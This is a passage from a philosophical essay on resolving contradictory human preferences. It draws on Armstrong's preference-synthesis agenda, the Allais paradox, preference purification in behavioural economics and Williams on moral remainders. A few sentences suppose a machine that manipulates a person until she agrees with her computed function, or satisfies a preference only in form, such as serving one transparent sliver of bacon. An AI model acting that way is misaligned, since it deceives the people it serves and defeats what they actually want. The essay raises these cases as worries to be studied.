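That settles only the choice between always and never. Suppose, more realistically, that the first bacon breakfasts of the week give most of the pleasure and the first bowls of porridge do most of the good, so that each reward grows with the square root of its share of the mornings. With weights of 60 for bacon and 50 for porridge, Ruth's best week has four bacon mornings. If the weight for bacon is 45 instead, it has three. If she still eats bacon four times a week, her bias in the relative sense is one extra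 bacon breakfast a week.

The averaging has the strange consequence that Ruth's meta-preference, however strongly she holds it, can never cut the weight of her preference for bacon by more than half, because it comes too late in half of the orders. Even a meta-preference with a weight of 100 would leave the preference for bacon with a weight of 30.

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda drops the averaging and has meta-preferences act directly on the preferences below them. *Full toy model for preference learning* works through this version with a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot also cares about where objects lie on a conveyor belt, but it has a meta-preference that only the bins should matter. This meta-preference reduces the belt preferences to zero because its weight is larger than theirs. By the same rule, Ruth's preference for bacon would fall to 30 instead of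 45, and her best week would have two bacon mornings.

The later version also combines preferences differently. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* chooses the function with the least "energy", a weighted total of its mismatches with the person's separate preferences. Each weight measures both how much she prefers one thing to another and how much it matters to get that comparison right. A weak preference therefore specifies only a small difference in value, and a mismatch with it adds little to the total. Armstrong uses one number for both because the two generally seem to go together in humans. But the judge of a competition may find two finalists almost equal and still care very much about putting the right one first.

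The weights can also depend on how an idea is introduced. Suppose Ruth could have liposuction at no cost, which would let her eat bacon and stay slim. She has never thought about it, so her objection to it has weight 0. She will oppose it if someone introduces it with "lazy people can cheat by...", but she won't mind if they begin with "efficient people can optimise by...". Armstrong would use her expected weight across possible futures in which she forms a view naturally, without undue influence from the machine. He suggests discounting later views by a factor of 0.999 a day, so an opinion two years away counts about half as much as one today.

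*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* leaves open which futures count as natural, and Armstrong calls this a critical problem. The answer also affects what counts as bias. If someone decides that the "lazy" opening is undue influence, they also decide that the distaste it produces is not one of Ruth's values.

### Disowning a desire and wanting its opposite

Endorsing the opposite of a preference also leads to a different reward function than disowning it. Suppose Ruth's wish to be slim still has weight 50, and she comes to hold a second preference with weight 70, either "I want to be fat" or "I don't want to care about my weight."

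If she wants to be fat, the weight on slimness becomes 50 − 70 = −20, so a machine following the function would try to make her fatter. If she only wants not to care about being slim, her new value unendorses the slimness reward. Armstrong lets unendorsement reduce a positive weight to zero but no further, so the machine would ignore how slim she is.

The floor at zero is a sensible protection. Without it, a person who was tired of worrying about her looks could end up with a function that rewards losing them. With the floor, disapproval, however strong, can at most remove a reward, and reversing the reward requires a desire for the opposite.

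### Adequate rather than elegant

All these rules look rather improvised, which Armstrong intends, because he thinks that people who try to resolve human values usually aim for too much elegance. Some, he says, end up with a complete theory that ignores most of what people care about, such as hedonic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and suffering. Others analyse one tiny part of the problem very thoroughly, as in the many papers about trolley problems, which ask whether to sacrifice one person to save several.

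*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* aims for an "adequate" resolution of a person's values. The resolution must not lead to outcomes that are disastrous by her current values, and any strong value or meta-preference she holds must strongly influence the final function unless her other values strongly oppose it.

Armstrong gave his reasons in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast about the research agenda. He considers the risk of losing valuable preferences much greater than any gain in simplicity. This makes him wary of reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by revising her preferences until they agree with her meta-preferences. A person with no preferences at all would easily meet that condition. If the process would lead many different minds to similar values, he takes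 that as a sign that it has removed much of what they started with.

He also objects that each stage of such a process is judged by the process's own standards, so it could end up very far from where it started. He would rather keep the result close to the person it came from. The result may depart from some of her preferences, because some rest on false beliefs and others are too vague to survive the process. But it is wrong from her point of view if it strongly contradicts what she would want.

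This seems right as a warning against tidy theories, but it helps much less with the preferences that produce the puzzle. The first condition rules out disasters, and few people would call missing a plate of bacon a disaster. The second protects a strong value unless other values strongly oppose it, and Ruth has two strong values that conflict, so either breakfast would be adequate.

Armstrong would reply that preferences seldom clash so starkly. He told the Future of Life Institute that very few human preferences are "exactly anti-aligned", so adding them up resolves most contradictions. Someone with both altruistic and murderous impulses could give to charity and play violent computer games. Preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only the truth, seem more fragile to him, and he would combine them by a different rule so that none loses too much. The default would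 favour Ruth's long-term wish to be slim but still allow her the occasional cake.

He gives examples of this but no count, and the word "exactly" makes the claim easier to defend than it should be. Two preferences don't have to be exact opposites for one of them to lose every time. Suppose that the pleasure of bacon and the benefit of porridge both grew in proportion to the number of mornings, so that the first plate of the week was worth no more than the last. With weights of 45 and 50, Ruth's best week would then have seven bowls of porridge and no bacon, even though the weights differ by only five points. A weighted sum produces a compromise only when the first helpings of each thing are worth more than later ones.

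Some people also hold values that a compromise would ruin. Armstrong mentions those who strongly prefer 100% total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare, to a mixture of 99.99% total utilitarianism and 0.01% something else. Similarly, a strict vegetarian who had to eat meat one day a year would not consider her preference 99.7% satisfied.

### What it costs to keep quirks

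If a designer isn't sure whether one of Ruth's habits is a value or a bias, Armstrong would keep it in the function, because he is more afraid of losing a valid preference than of promoting an illegitimate bias. In *The low cost of human preference incoherence*, a post from March 2019, he adds that keeping the extra quirks loses little.

He argues by analogy with price controls. If a government caps the price of bread once and then leaves the market alone, bakers gradually make their loaves smaller and sell more cake and cake-like products in place of the expensive breads. Bakers and customers lose a little because the balance between bread and cake is no longer what they would have chosen, but they lose much less than if everyone had carried on as before at the new price. A government that kept responding, with rules on the size and quality of loaves and then on cake, could make its control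 effective, but it would cause much larger losses.

Armstrong thinks quirks are like the one-off rule. They have to compete with a person's other preferences, and they don't generalise well, so a capable machine could work around them. He points out that institutions already do this. Most people dislike weighing lives against one another, yet health systems do it routinely, through bureaucratic decisions that spare any individual the pain of choosing. Likewise, a machine that had to respect people's fear of terrorism could make them feel safe with spectacular security displays, while diverting as little effort as possible from preventing other causes of death. More powerful machines would find more such strategies, so satisfying each quirk would interfere relatively less with people's other preferences.

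One reader found the bread example "really worrying" because a machine might bypass people's preferences as well as their biases. Armstrong replied that the machine would also be satisfying those preferences: in the terrorism case, it should prevent deaths from attacks and from other causes. Another reader imagined wanting something sweet, asking for a cucumber in the mistaken belief that cucumbers are sweet, and getting the cucumber. Armstrong thought a closer comparison was someone who wants something sweet except between two and three in the afternoon. A shop could stock only sweet things and keep him out for that hour.

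I think the first reader has the stronger argument, as the bread example shows. The price control costs little because it fails. Presumably the government wanted people to be able to afford bread, but they get smaller loaves at the permitted price. Suppose Ruth's function includes a rule that she gets bacon on Sundays, because that is how her family always ate. A machine designed mainly to keep her slim could serve her one transparent sliver each Sunday. This would satisfy the rule and barely affect her weight, but it would leave out what she liked about Sundays.

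Armstrong could say that this will rarely happen to a real value. Someone who cares about good food shows it at dinner and on holiday as well as on Sunday mornings, so a machine that evaded that preference in one setting would still have to satisfy it in all the others. That is a fair answer for broad concerns, but it doesn't help with the many narrow ones people endorse, such as a particular ritual, a promise to one person, or the wish to die at home. To the machine, these would look just like quirks. The designer kept the quirks because he couldn't tell which were valid, so he can't rely on the machine to evade only the invalid ones.

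Keeping quirks therefore loses little when the machine satisfies them only in form, but may lose a lot when it satisfies them in substance. Armstrong calls the argument "reasoning by weak analogy" and says that it needs more work. It does support the smaller claim that a few harmless oddities left in the function by mistake won't ruin the result.

### Whether the label criticises anyone

The main objection to this view is that whether Ruth counts as biased depends on the method used to resolve her preferences, so calling her biased doesn't criticize her. With the weights above, one method allows her three plates of bacon a week and another allows two. If she eats three, she is biased by the second method but not by the first. Averaging over orders can remove the label even though she has the same preferences and eats the same amount.

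Some of the numbers in a function may not describe the person at all. The sorting robot has no preference between a blue egg on the conveyor belt and a blue egg anywhere else. The method still has to score both groups, so it gives them the same average, which makes the value of some places on the belt positive. *Full toy model for preference learning* admits that common sense would never make them positive. Until the robot's meta-preference removes these scores, the robot could count as biased for promptly taking an egg off the belt, even though the scores it ignored came from the method and not from its preferences.

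Armstrong can reply that the label was never meant to criticise. The lesson he drew from his list in 2021 was that people should check they mean the same thing by "bias". The relative sense of the word is also useful, because a designer who has built a function for Ruth needs to know where her behaviour will depart from it, if only to predict what she will do. Armstrong also doesn't claim that his method finds the one correct function. He told the Future of Life Institute that he didn't think any synthesised preference was "intrinsically wrong" as long as it reflected some of the preferences that went into it. If several functions are acceptable, departing from one of them can hardly be a mistake in itself.

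I think this reply succeeds, but Armstrong can't use "bias" only in this relative sense. When he worries about promoting an "illegitimate bias" to a preference, he must have another sense in mind, because in the relative sense a bias that gets into the function is no longer a bias. He needs the error sense at the start, when he discounts preferences that rest on false beliefs, and the relative sense at the end, when he labels the preferences the function leaves out. He can use both without contradiction. But calling an endorsed preference a bias because it was left out at the end makes it sound as though it had also been discounted at the start.

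Someone might still use the method to criticize Ruth's choices by pointing to the preferences it is built from. Her own meta-preference lowered the weight the function gives to bacon, so when she eats too much of it, she falls short by her own standards and not just the designer's. This is the best argument for giving the function some authority over her, but it depends on how far to trust what people say about their own preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* warns that humans often say things about such matters that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them. A commenter on *A theory of human values* worried that the scheme would lock in whatever each person's meta-preferences happened to imply, but would be less concerned if the person were someone like the philosopher William MacAskill.

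Ruth's case is less dramatic but has the same weakness. In the 2018 version, slimness wins only if her meta-preference has a weight above 20. She might well give it 30 on the morning after a lapse and 10 on the last day of a good holiday. Armstrong's averaging over possible futures would smooth out this variation, but it would produce a weight she never holds. He describes a person whose weight for some value will turn out to be either 0 or 10, with equal probability. The machine uses 5, so the person will always disagree with it, whichever weight she ends up with.

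If she also wants to agree with her own function, that gives the machine an incentive to manipulate her until she does. Armstrong notes that she might consider this dubious. He also notes that many people would reject on principle any function a machine computed for them, because they don't like being told what they want. He wasn't sure how to resolve this, or even whether it was much of a problem.

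## The view that contradictions reveal mistakes about what a person truly wants

Many economists and some philosophers believe that a person has consistent true preferences beneath her contradictory ones. On this view, if Ruth thought about breakfast carefully enough, one of her two preferences would turn out to be a mistake. That preference would be a bias in the error sense, and a good resolution would discover that bias rather than create it. Armstrong noticed that many people would resent a machine that computed their preferences for them. They might mind less if it only uncovered what they had wanted all along.

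### Savage corrects himself

The classic example is about money. In May 1952, during a lunch break at a conference in Paris, the economist Maurice Allais put two choices to Leonard Savage, who was there to present his axioms of rational choice. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct what happened. The first choice was between Gambles 1 and 2, and the second was between Gambles 3 and 4:

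- Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain.
- Gamble 2 has a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Gamble 3 has an 11% chance of $500,000 and an 89% chance of nothing.
- Gamble 4 has a 10% chance of $2,500,000 and a 90% chance of nothing.

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. This is the Allais paradox with prizes half as large, and the same arithmetic rules out his pair of choices. If winning nothing is worth 0 to him and $500,000 is worth more than 10/11 as much as $2,500,000, his theory requires him to choose Gambles 1 and 3. If $500,000 is worth less than that, he must choose Gambles 2 and 4.

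Savage had broken his own rules and it bothered him. He later pictured the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If one of the tickets from 12 to 100 comes up, neither choice makes a difference. Savage therefore looked only at the first eleven tickets, where Gamble 3 is identical to Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 2. Both choices then came down to whether he would swap a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He would rather keep the gift, so he concluded that he preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He wrote that in reversing his earlier preference for Gamble 4 he had "corrected an error", although that gamble still attracted him.

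He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio, which brings the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trivial. Then he thinks that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and he decides he was wrong to want one.

The view is attractive because this experience is familiar. But the man could have reasoned the other way and decided that he was being stingy when he considered the radio separately, and that he had a better sense of proportion in the showroom. Dietrich and colleagues observe that Savage never explains what makes one comparison correct and the other mistaken.

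The lottery example has the same gap. When Savage asked himself about the gift, he was consulting his taste about a third choice, and someone more willing to take risks would have kept Gamble 4 and given up Gamble 1. The arithmetic shows only that one of the two preferences must be given up if the axioms are binding, and Allais didn't think they were. Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, traces their dispute to irreconcilable epistemological positions, so more reflection would probably not have led them to agree.

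### What to take away

Savage revised his own preferences. Finding another person's true preferences requires a rule for what to remove from her current ones, and the best-known proposals use different rules.

The economist John Harsanyi, in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her true preferences. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi also excluded sadism, envy and malice when adding up the welfare of different people, but for a moral reason, since a sadist may truly want to hurt others. Philosophers who speak of "laundered" preferences may mean preferences adjusted in either way, but only the first adjustment is meant to correct mistakes about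 what a person wants.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use a similar rule in *Nudge* (2008), their book on steering people's choices without restricting them. They aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves", but count only the judgments people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. A cafeteria manager who follows *Nudge* might put fruit at the front of the counter, assuming her customers would choose it under those conditions.

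In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a machine far more powerful than its makers should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The machine would act only where these extrapolated wishes cohere. Like Armstrong's method, the proposal uses meta-preferences, since the extrapolation depends partly on what kind of person someone wishes to be. It was meant for humanity as a whole, but the extrapolation starts from individuals.

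All three rules would correct Ruth's desire to be slim if she had it only because she wrongly expected slimness to make her happy. They have much less to correct if she is calm, well informed and still wants both the pleasure and the slimness. Thaler and Sunstein's requirement of complete self-control does not settle the matter in favour of porridge, because eating bacon is a failure of self-control only if she really prefers porridge, which is what the rule was supposed to determine. She might also need self-control to stop counting calories and enjoy herself on Sunday mornings.

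Yudkowsky's proposal allows for some contradictions to remain unresolved, which he calls "muddle". For example, a person might not want a banana tomorrow if he gets one, but complain that he wanted one if he doesn't. More knowledge would not obviously help him, because it would tell him in advance that he was going to be dissatisfied either way.

### The perfectly informed adviser

One can also picture Ruth's true preferences as the advice of a second Ruth who knows everything relevant about every life open to the first. In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), the philosopher David Sobel doubted that such an adviser could exist. To compare two lives fairly, she would have to live both, because a written report would not convey what each is like from the inside.

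If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, the earlier lives affect how she experiences the later ones. Sobel's example is a member of an Amish community, whose life is the way it is partly because he has never known the alternatives. An adviser who remembered a hundred other lives could not find out what it is like to live his. Ruth's adviser has the same problem on a smaller scale, because part of the pleasure of a careless breakfast is not thinking about its consequences, and the adviser knows all of them in exact detail.

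Sobel also considered an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and regains all her memories at the end. She would then have to take in many incompatible outlooks at once, and the shock of recovering them might affect how she weighed them. If it did, her weighing would be a poor reason to call an outlook she rejected a mistake.

Connie Rosati raised a different doubt in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). Information changes people in ways that depend on the character they start with. A timid person who vividly experienced every possible disaster might become unable to enjoy anything. Once the adviser knows everything, she may have a personality that Ruth neither shares nor admires, and Ruth could fairly ask why the adviser's preferences should count as her own true ones. One could answer by choosing an adviser whose character Ruth approves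 of, as Yudkowsky's phrase about the people we wish we were suggests. But Ruth admires both disciplined people and people who enjoy their food, so she may approve of two advisers who disagree.

Neither philosopher's argument applies to modest corrections. Ruth can learn that the porridge contains more sugar than the bacon without having lived many different lives. The doubts grow as a theory relies on more idealisation, and a theory meant to resolve every conflict needs a great deal of it.

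### The rational agent inside

Behavioural economists look for true preferences because they want to measure how well off people are by how far they get what they prefer, but their experiments keep finding that people's choices depend on things that shouldn't matter. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) examines the usual solution, which is to treat the inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstruct the preferences behind them. The paper calls this "preference purification", a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

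In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and the median student valued the mug at $3.12. Others were first given the mug and then said at what prices they would sell it back, and their median was $7.12. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, so the difference is hard to justify, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

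Infante and colleagues argue that defenders of purification imagine a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, which the shell distorts when the person makes choices. Psychologists can describe the shell, with its lapses of attention and memory, but nobody has described the reasoning by which the agent arrives at consistent preferences. Some economists identify the agent with the slow, deliberate thinking that psychologists call System 2. But System 2 evolved later than the fast, automatic System 1 and seems largely to support it, so there is little reason to expect System 2 to produce a full set of preferences alone.

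To test the idea, they imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Would he choose the same dessert however the cafeteria arranged the counter?

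SuperReasoner would choose the same dessert wherever it sat on the counter if his reasons settled which dessert was better. But suppose nothing he knows determines how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is in front, and if he follows it, he breaks no principle of sound reasoning, since he had to choose something. So the choices of someone who makes no mistakes can depend on how the counter is arranged, and the same dependence in Joe needn't be a sign of error. If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, arbitrarily if necessary, and it would be implausible to say that Joe had held it all along.

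Purification can also look more scientific than it is. The economists Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed a statistical version for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. Their method assumes that people weigh probabilities unevenly, so that going from 99% to 100% matters more to them than going from 10% to 11%. That would explain Savage's first choices. The method then replaces the uneven weights with the true probabilities, as if the patient had misjudged them. But Savage hadn't misjudged the probabilities, because Allais told him every one. He cared more about a 1% difference when it made the outcome certain.

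Infante and colleagues don't object to tidying the answers if the doctor needs a consistent model. They call this "regularisation". An economist who models unemployment does the same when she assigns one home to a worker who has two, without claiming that the worker is wrong about where he lives. This is very close to the relative sense of bias, in which a departure from the model doesn't imply that the patient made a mistake. The critics also accept that some choices are mistakes, such as buying the same electricity from a more expensive supplier because the tariffs are confusing. Everyone agrees that paying less for the same thing is better, but there is no agreed ranking of Ruth's breakfasts.

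Thoma (2020) calls the critique powerful and asks how economists can now measure welfare without being paternalistic. Sugden's own answer is to value people's opportunities to choose, whether or not their preferences are consistent.

### Hausman's cake

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, replied that purification does not require an inner agent. His example is a man who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these ordinary facts show that health and appearance matter more to the man than sweets. If so, his choice of cake is a mistake, regardless of the psychological process behind it.

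Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer in *‘On the Econ within’* by filling in the story differently. Joe cares about his health but also thinks that small pleasures matter. He admires people who stick to their resolutions, but he sees a place for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted bringing too little money to buy it. If asked which situation shows his true self, Joe may answer differently depending on where he is at the time.

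Hausman is right that some true preferences don't require an inner agent. If Joe wanted to be rid of his sweet tooth, and said so in the cafeteria as well as at the mirror, that would be good evidence that eating the cake was a mistake by his own standards. But the example works because Joe would regret only eating the cake, not skipping it. A person who endorses both sides of a conflict has regrets whichever way she chooses, so we can no longer use Hausman's facts to identify either choice as a mistake.

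Hausman also suggested eliciting preferences in experiments that present the options without bias. Decades of data support the critics on this point. An experimenter can ask someone which of two options she prefers, or ask how much money each is worth to her and compare the amounts. Both methods seem neutral, but they give opposite answers for some pairs of options.

A defender could drop psychology altogether and define Ruth's purified preferences as those of the nearest consistent Ruth, who differs from the actual one in as few attitudes as possible. This definition needs no hidden agent because it depends only on how her attitudes fit together. But there may be several nearest Ruths, just as niplav's fewest-changes method often returns several equally good rankings. If nothing about Ruth determines which of her preferences is the mistaken one, it would be odd to say that she had been mistaken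 about one of them all along.

### Ranking only what no choice disputes

A more cautious approach gives up the promise of a complete ranking. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, whose final version appeared in 2009, propose that one option counts as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose bacon, porridge and cold toast are always on offer, and Ruth sometimes orders breakfast the evening before:

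| When Ruth chooses | What she chooses |
|---|---|
| The evening before, after a large dinner | Porridge |
| In the morning, hungry | Bacon |

She never chooses toast when bacon or porridge is available, so both rank above it. She chose bacon over porridge in the morning and porridge over bacon in the evening, so those two remain unranked. Under this criterion, neither choice counts as a mistake.

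The criterion also handles cycles. Suppose Ruth prefers visiting her sister to the painting class, the class to the walk, and the walk to visiting her sister, but visits her sister when all three are available. The visit ranks above the class, and the class above the walk, because she never chooses the lower-ranked option when the higher-ranked one is available. The walk no longer ranks above the visit, because she has chosen the visit with the walk available. Whichever option she chose from the three, the one she prefers to it would no longer rank above it, so the criterion can't produce a cycle. It leaves the walk and the visit unranked, while the methods that force a single function on her reverse her preference for the walk over the visit.

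According to Bernheim and Rangel, this criterion ranks more options than any other that never overrules a choice. But it may still rank very few. If Ruth once takes the toast because she is half asleep, the criterion no longer ranks the toast below anything else that was available, and each further odd choice removes more of the ranking.

They therefore allow an economist to set aside suspect choices, which a person makes when something impairs her ability to attend to information, process it or carry out what she intends. If morning hunger impairs Ruth's attention, only the evening choice counts, and porridge ranks above bacon. But a large dinner may equally impair her ability to imagine being hungry, in which case only the morning choice counts, and bacon ranks above porridge. In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a snack for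 the following week. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, regardless of when it would be delivered. Hunger seems to have made the Mars bars more vivid to them. The experiment can't show whether the workers saw the bars too vividly in the afternoon or not vividly enough after lunch.

Infante and colleagues argue that setting aside suspect choices makes the approach similar to purification. Bernheim's *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, which predates their critique, in effect answers it. The paper defines welfare directly by what people choose and avoids assumptions about underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify, so there is no inner agent to discover. This is a good defence of the basic criterion, but that criterion does not identify a mistake in a conflict like Ruth's. To identify one, an economist has to declare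 her evening or morning choice suspect, which requires a normative assumption about which of her states of mind to trust.

### Whether reasoning can remove a preference

The mistake view also depends on reflection resolving contradictions in people's preferences, as it appears to have done for Savage. In *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018) ask how far reasoning can do this. Their model formalises ideas of the philosopher John Broome, who complained that many writers describe what rationality requires and simply assume that people can reason their way to it.

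In the model, a person has a set of attitudes, such as beliefs, intentions and preferences. When she reasons, she brings some of these to mind and forms a new one that seems to her to follow. Requirements of rationality come in three kinds:

- A closedness requirement says that if she has certain attitudes, she must also have another. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C.
- A consistency requirement says that if she has certain attitudes, she must lack another. If she prefers A to B, she must not prefer B to A.
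- A completeness requirement says that if she lacks certain attitudes, she must have another. If she neither prefers A to B nor is indifferent, she must prefer B to A.

Dietrich and colleagues conclude from three theorems that reasoning can satisfy closedness requirements but not the other two. It fails with consistency because it adds attitudes but never deletes any.

Ruth's Sundays show how badly this can go. She prefers her sister to the class, the class to the walk, and the walk to her sister. From the first two preferences, she can validly reason her way to preferring her sister to the walk, but she still prefers the walk to her sister. Applying the same rule to the other two pairs of preferences leads her to prefer the class to her sister and the walk to the class. She now prefers every option to every other, without having made an error in reasoning.

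Something other than reasoning must remove the surplus preference. In Savage's case, reasoning from the lottery tickets gave him a preference for Gamble 3 over Gamble 4 while he still had the opposite one. Dietrich and colleagues think the old preference then faded automatically, helped by his discomfort at holding both. They suggest that the old one faded, rather than the new one, because he approved of the table of tickets as the right way to look at the problem. His approval is unsurprising, since his whole theory uses such tables. Someone who had never read him might find that the new preference faded instead, or that the old one came back as soon as she looked at the original percentages. In a small experiment in 1974, most participants stuck to their first choices after reading an argument against them.

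A policymaker also can't easily use Savage as a precedent for correcting other people. He had read the gambles correctly, had all the information about them and hadn't given in to temptation. By the standards Thaler and Sunstein list, it is hard to find fault with his first choices except that they conflicted with each other.

Savage seems to have been unsure what kind of error he had corrected. He conceded that in an important sense preferences "cannot be in error", but thought that in a "more subtle" sense they could be. Writing about finding himself with cyclic preferences, he said that when he looked at all three, he found at least one was "not a preference at all, at any rate not any more". That remark could apply to Ruth in two ways. If her liking for bacon was never a real preference, she was mistaken about what she wanted. If it was real until she reflected on it, she has changed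 her mind, and she did want last week's bacon when she ate it.

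## The view that an overruled value is still a value

Savage treated his preference for Gamble 4 like a belief that had turned out to be false. Several moral philosophers think most of what people care about doesn't work this way. There is no reason to keep a belief once it proves false, but if Ruth chooses the porridge, the bacon would still have been delicious. On their view, her liking for bacon doesn't become a bias when it loses a conflict, and it may leave a remainder, a continuing claim on her.

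### How desires differ from beliefs

The classic statement of this view is the philosopher Bernard Williams's 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency", reprinted in *Problems of the Self*. In one example, a man believes that a politician became a minister in October 1964 and that the same politician is a Conservative. If he learns that no one who became a minister that month was a Conservative, at least one of his beliefs starts to weaken, because they can't both be true. Another man is thirsty but too lazy to leave his chair, and the drinks are in another room. He can't satisfy both desires, but noticing this doesn't weaken either one.

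Beliefs and desires also differ after the decision. Someone who decides that a belief is false no longer holds it, but an overruled desire can return as a wish for something similar or, if the chance has gone for good, as regret. People can also regret losing a belief, as when a father has to accept that his son drowned, but his regret is explained by his desire for his son to be alive. Ruth's desire for the bacon is enough to explain why she regrets missing it.

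Williams thinks moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire in this respect. A man who breaks a promise in order to do something more important may be sure he acted for the best and still regret breaking it, and he may try to "make it up" to the person he let down. An extreme case is Agamemnon, the Greek commander of legend who killed his daughter so that his fleet could sail. If he lies awake afterwards, Williams writes, it is "not because of a doubt, but because of a certainty".

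These reactions are hard to explain if every conflict rests on a mistake. If the promise never bound the man who broke it, he should feel relieved to realize this. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought such a man should refine his principles, perhaps by adding an exception for cases like this one, so that the same situation would not trouble him again. Williams replies that the man might instead learn to avoid such situations, because both obligations apply in them.

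There is also a logical argument that one of the obligations must go. Suppose a man has promised to be in two places at noon:

1. He ought to go to the first place.
2. He ought to go to the second place.
3. So he ought to go to both.
4. He can't go to both.
5. Nobody ought to do what he can't do, so it is not the case that he ought to go to both.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. Williams avoids the contradiction by rejecting what he calls agglomeration, the step from the first two lines to the third. Many similar attitudes don't combine this way. For example, Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both. Williams admits that this doesn't disprove agglomeration for obligations, and Terrance McConnell's *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978) objects that anyone who believes in genuine dilemmas has to reject several very plausible principles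 of logic. The step has little appeal for preferences, since Ruth can want the bacon and want the porridge without wanting both.

Williams concludes that moral conflicts are not all "soluble without remainder". He accepts that someone whose desires keep frustrating one another may sensibly try to get rid of some, although a person who takes this too far misses out on having a life. But nobody can escape a moral claim just by losing interest in it. Ruth could train herself out of liking bacon without wronging anyone, but learning not to care about promises wouldn't excuse her for breaking one. The case for a remainder is therefore stronger for moral values than for appetites, and Armstrong's claim about endorsed preferences covers both.

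### Consistent values in an awkward world

In her 1980 paper "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency", the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus described a card game in which two players each turn up a card. Black cards beat red ones, and high cards beat low ones. If one player turns up a red ace and the other a black two, each wins by one of the rules. Yet the rules are consistent, because the cards could fall so that this never happens. Marcus defined consistency for moral principles in the same way. According to PhilArchive's summary of the paper, principles are consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible world.

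Greenspan (1983) illustrates the idea with a doctor who has two equally needy patients and time to save only one. The doctor ought to save each of them. Nothing is wrong with the principle that doctors should save their patients, and it would cause no conflict if a second doctor were on duty.

Ruth's general values are consistent in this sense, since she could satisfy both if bacon weren't fattening. But her rankings of this morning's two breakfasts still contradict each other, and a reward function has to rank the breakfasts, so it must sacrifice at least one of her rankings even under Marcus's definition. The definition does remove one reason for thinking that the losing value is defective, since the two values conflict here only because bacon is fattening.

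It also suggests a different remedy. Marcus thought people should arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts arise less often. A hospital can hire another doctor, and Ruth can look for a better porridge recipe. If her liking for tasty food were simply an error, she would have no reason to look for one.

Someone who takes $6 instead of $4 has nothing to regret, because the $6 buys everything the $4 would have. But someone who chooses porridge over bacon to stay slim still gives up the pleasure of bacon. In *Plural and Conflicting Values* (1990), Michael Stocker took such conflicts as a reason to believe that there are several kinds of good, none of which fully makes up for the loss of another.

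Thomas Hurka replied in 1996 that regret doesn't require different kinds of good. Suppose someone can relieve either a severe pain in one stranger or a milder pain in another. She should relieve the severe pain, but she can still regret the second stranger's suffering, even if pain is the only thing that matters. Hurka's argument seems right, and it means regret alone can't prove Stocker's pluralism. But the argument is consistent with the claim that an outweighed good is still good.

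Stocker's pluralism also doesn't rule out reward functions. A function that gives the porridge 6 and the bacon 4 ranks the porridge higher without implying that the two are good in the same way. It would be a mistake to treat the numbers like dollars and assume that the porridge includes everything good about the bacon.

### What regret can prove

Much of this argument rests on regret, which is doubtful evidence. Philippa Foot, in "Moral Realism and Moral Dilemma" (1983), objected that a feeling doesn't show that the thought behind it is true. People can feel guilty about giving away a dead relative's belongings while being sure there is nothing wrong with it. If regret over a broken promise is like that, it is evidence about the person's upbringing but not about whether he still had some obligation to keep the promise.

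Earl Conee's "Against Moral Dilemmas" (1982) denied that anyone is ever truly obliged to do two incompatible things. A critic who agrees can accept that regret is often reasonable and say that it is regret about the loss. A woman who loses a leg in an operation that saves her life will regret losing the leg, but she needn't think she should have refused the operation.

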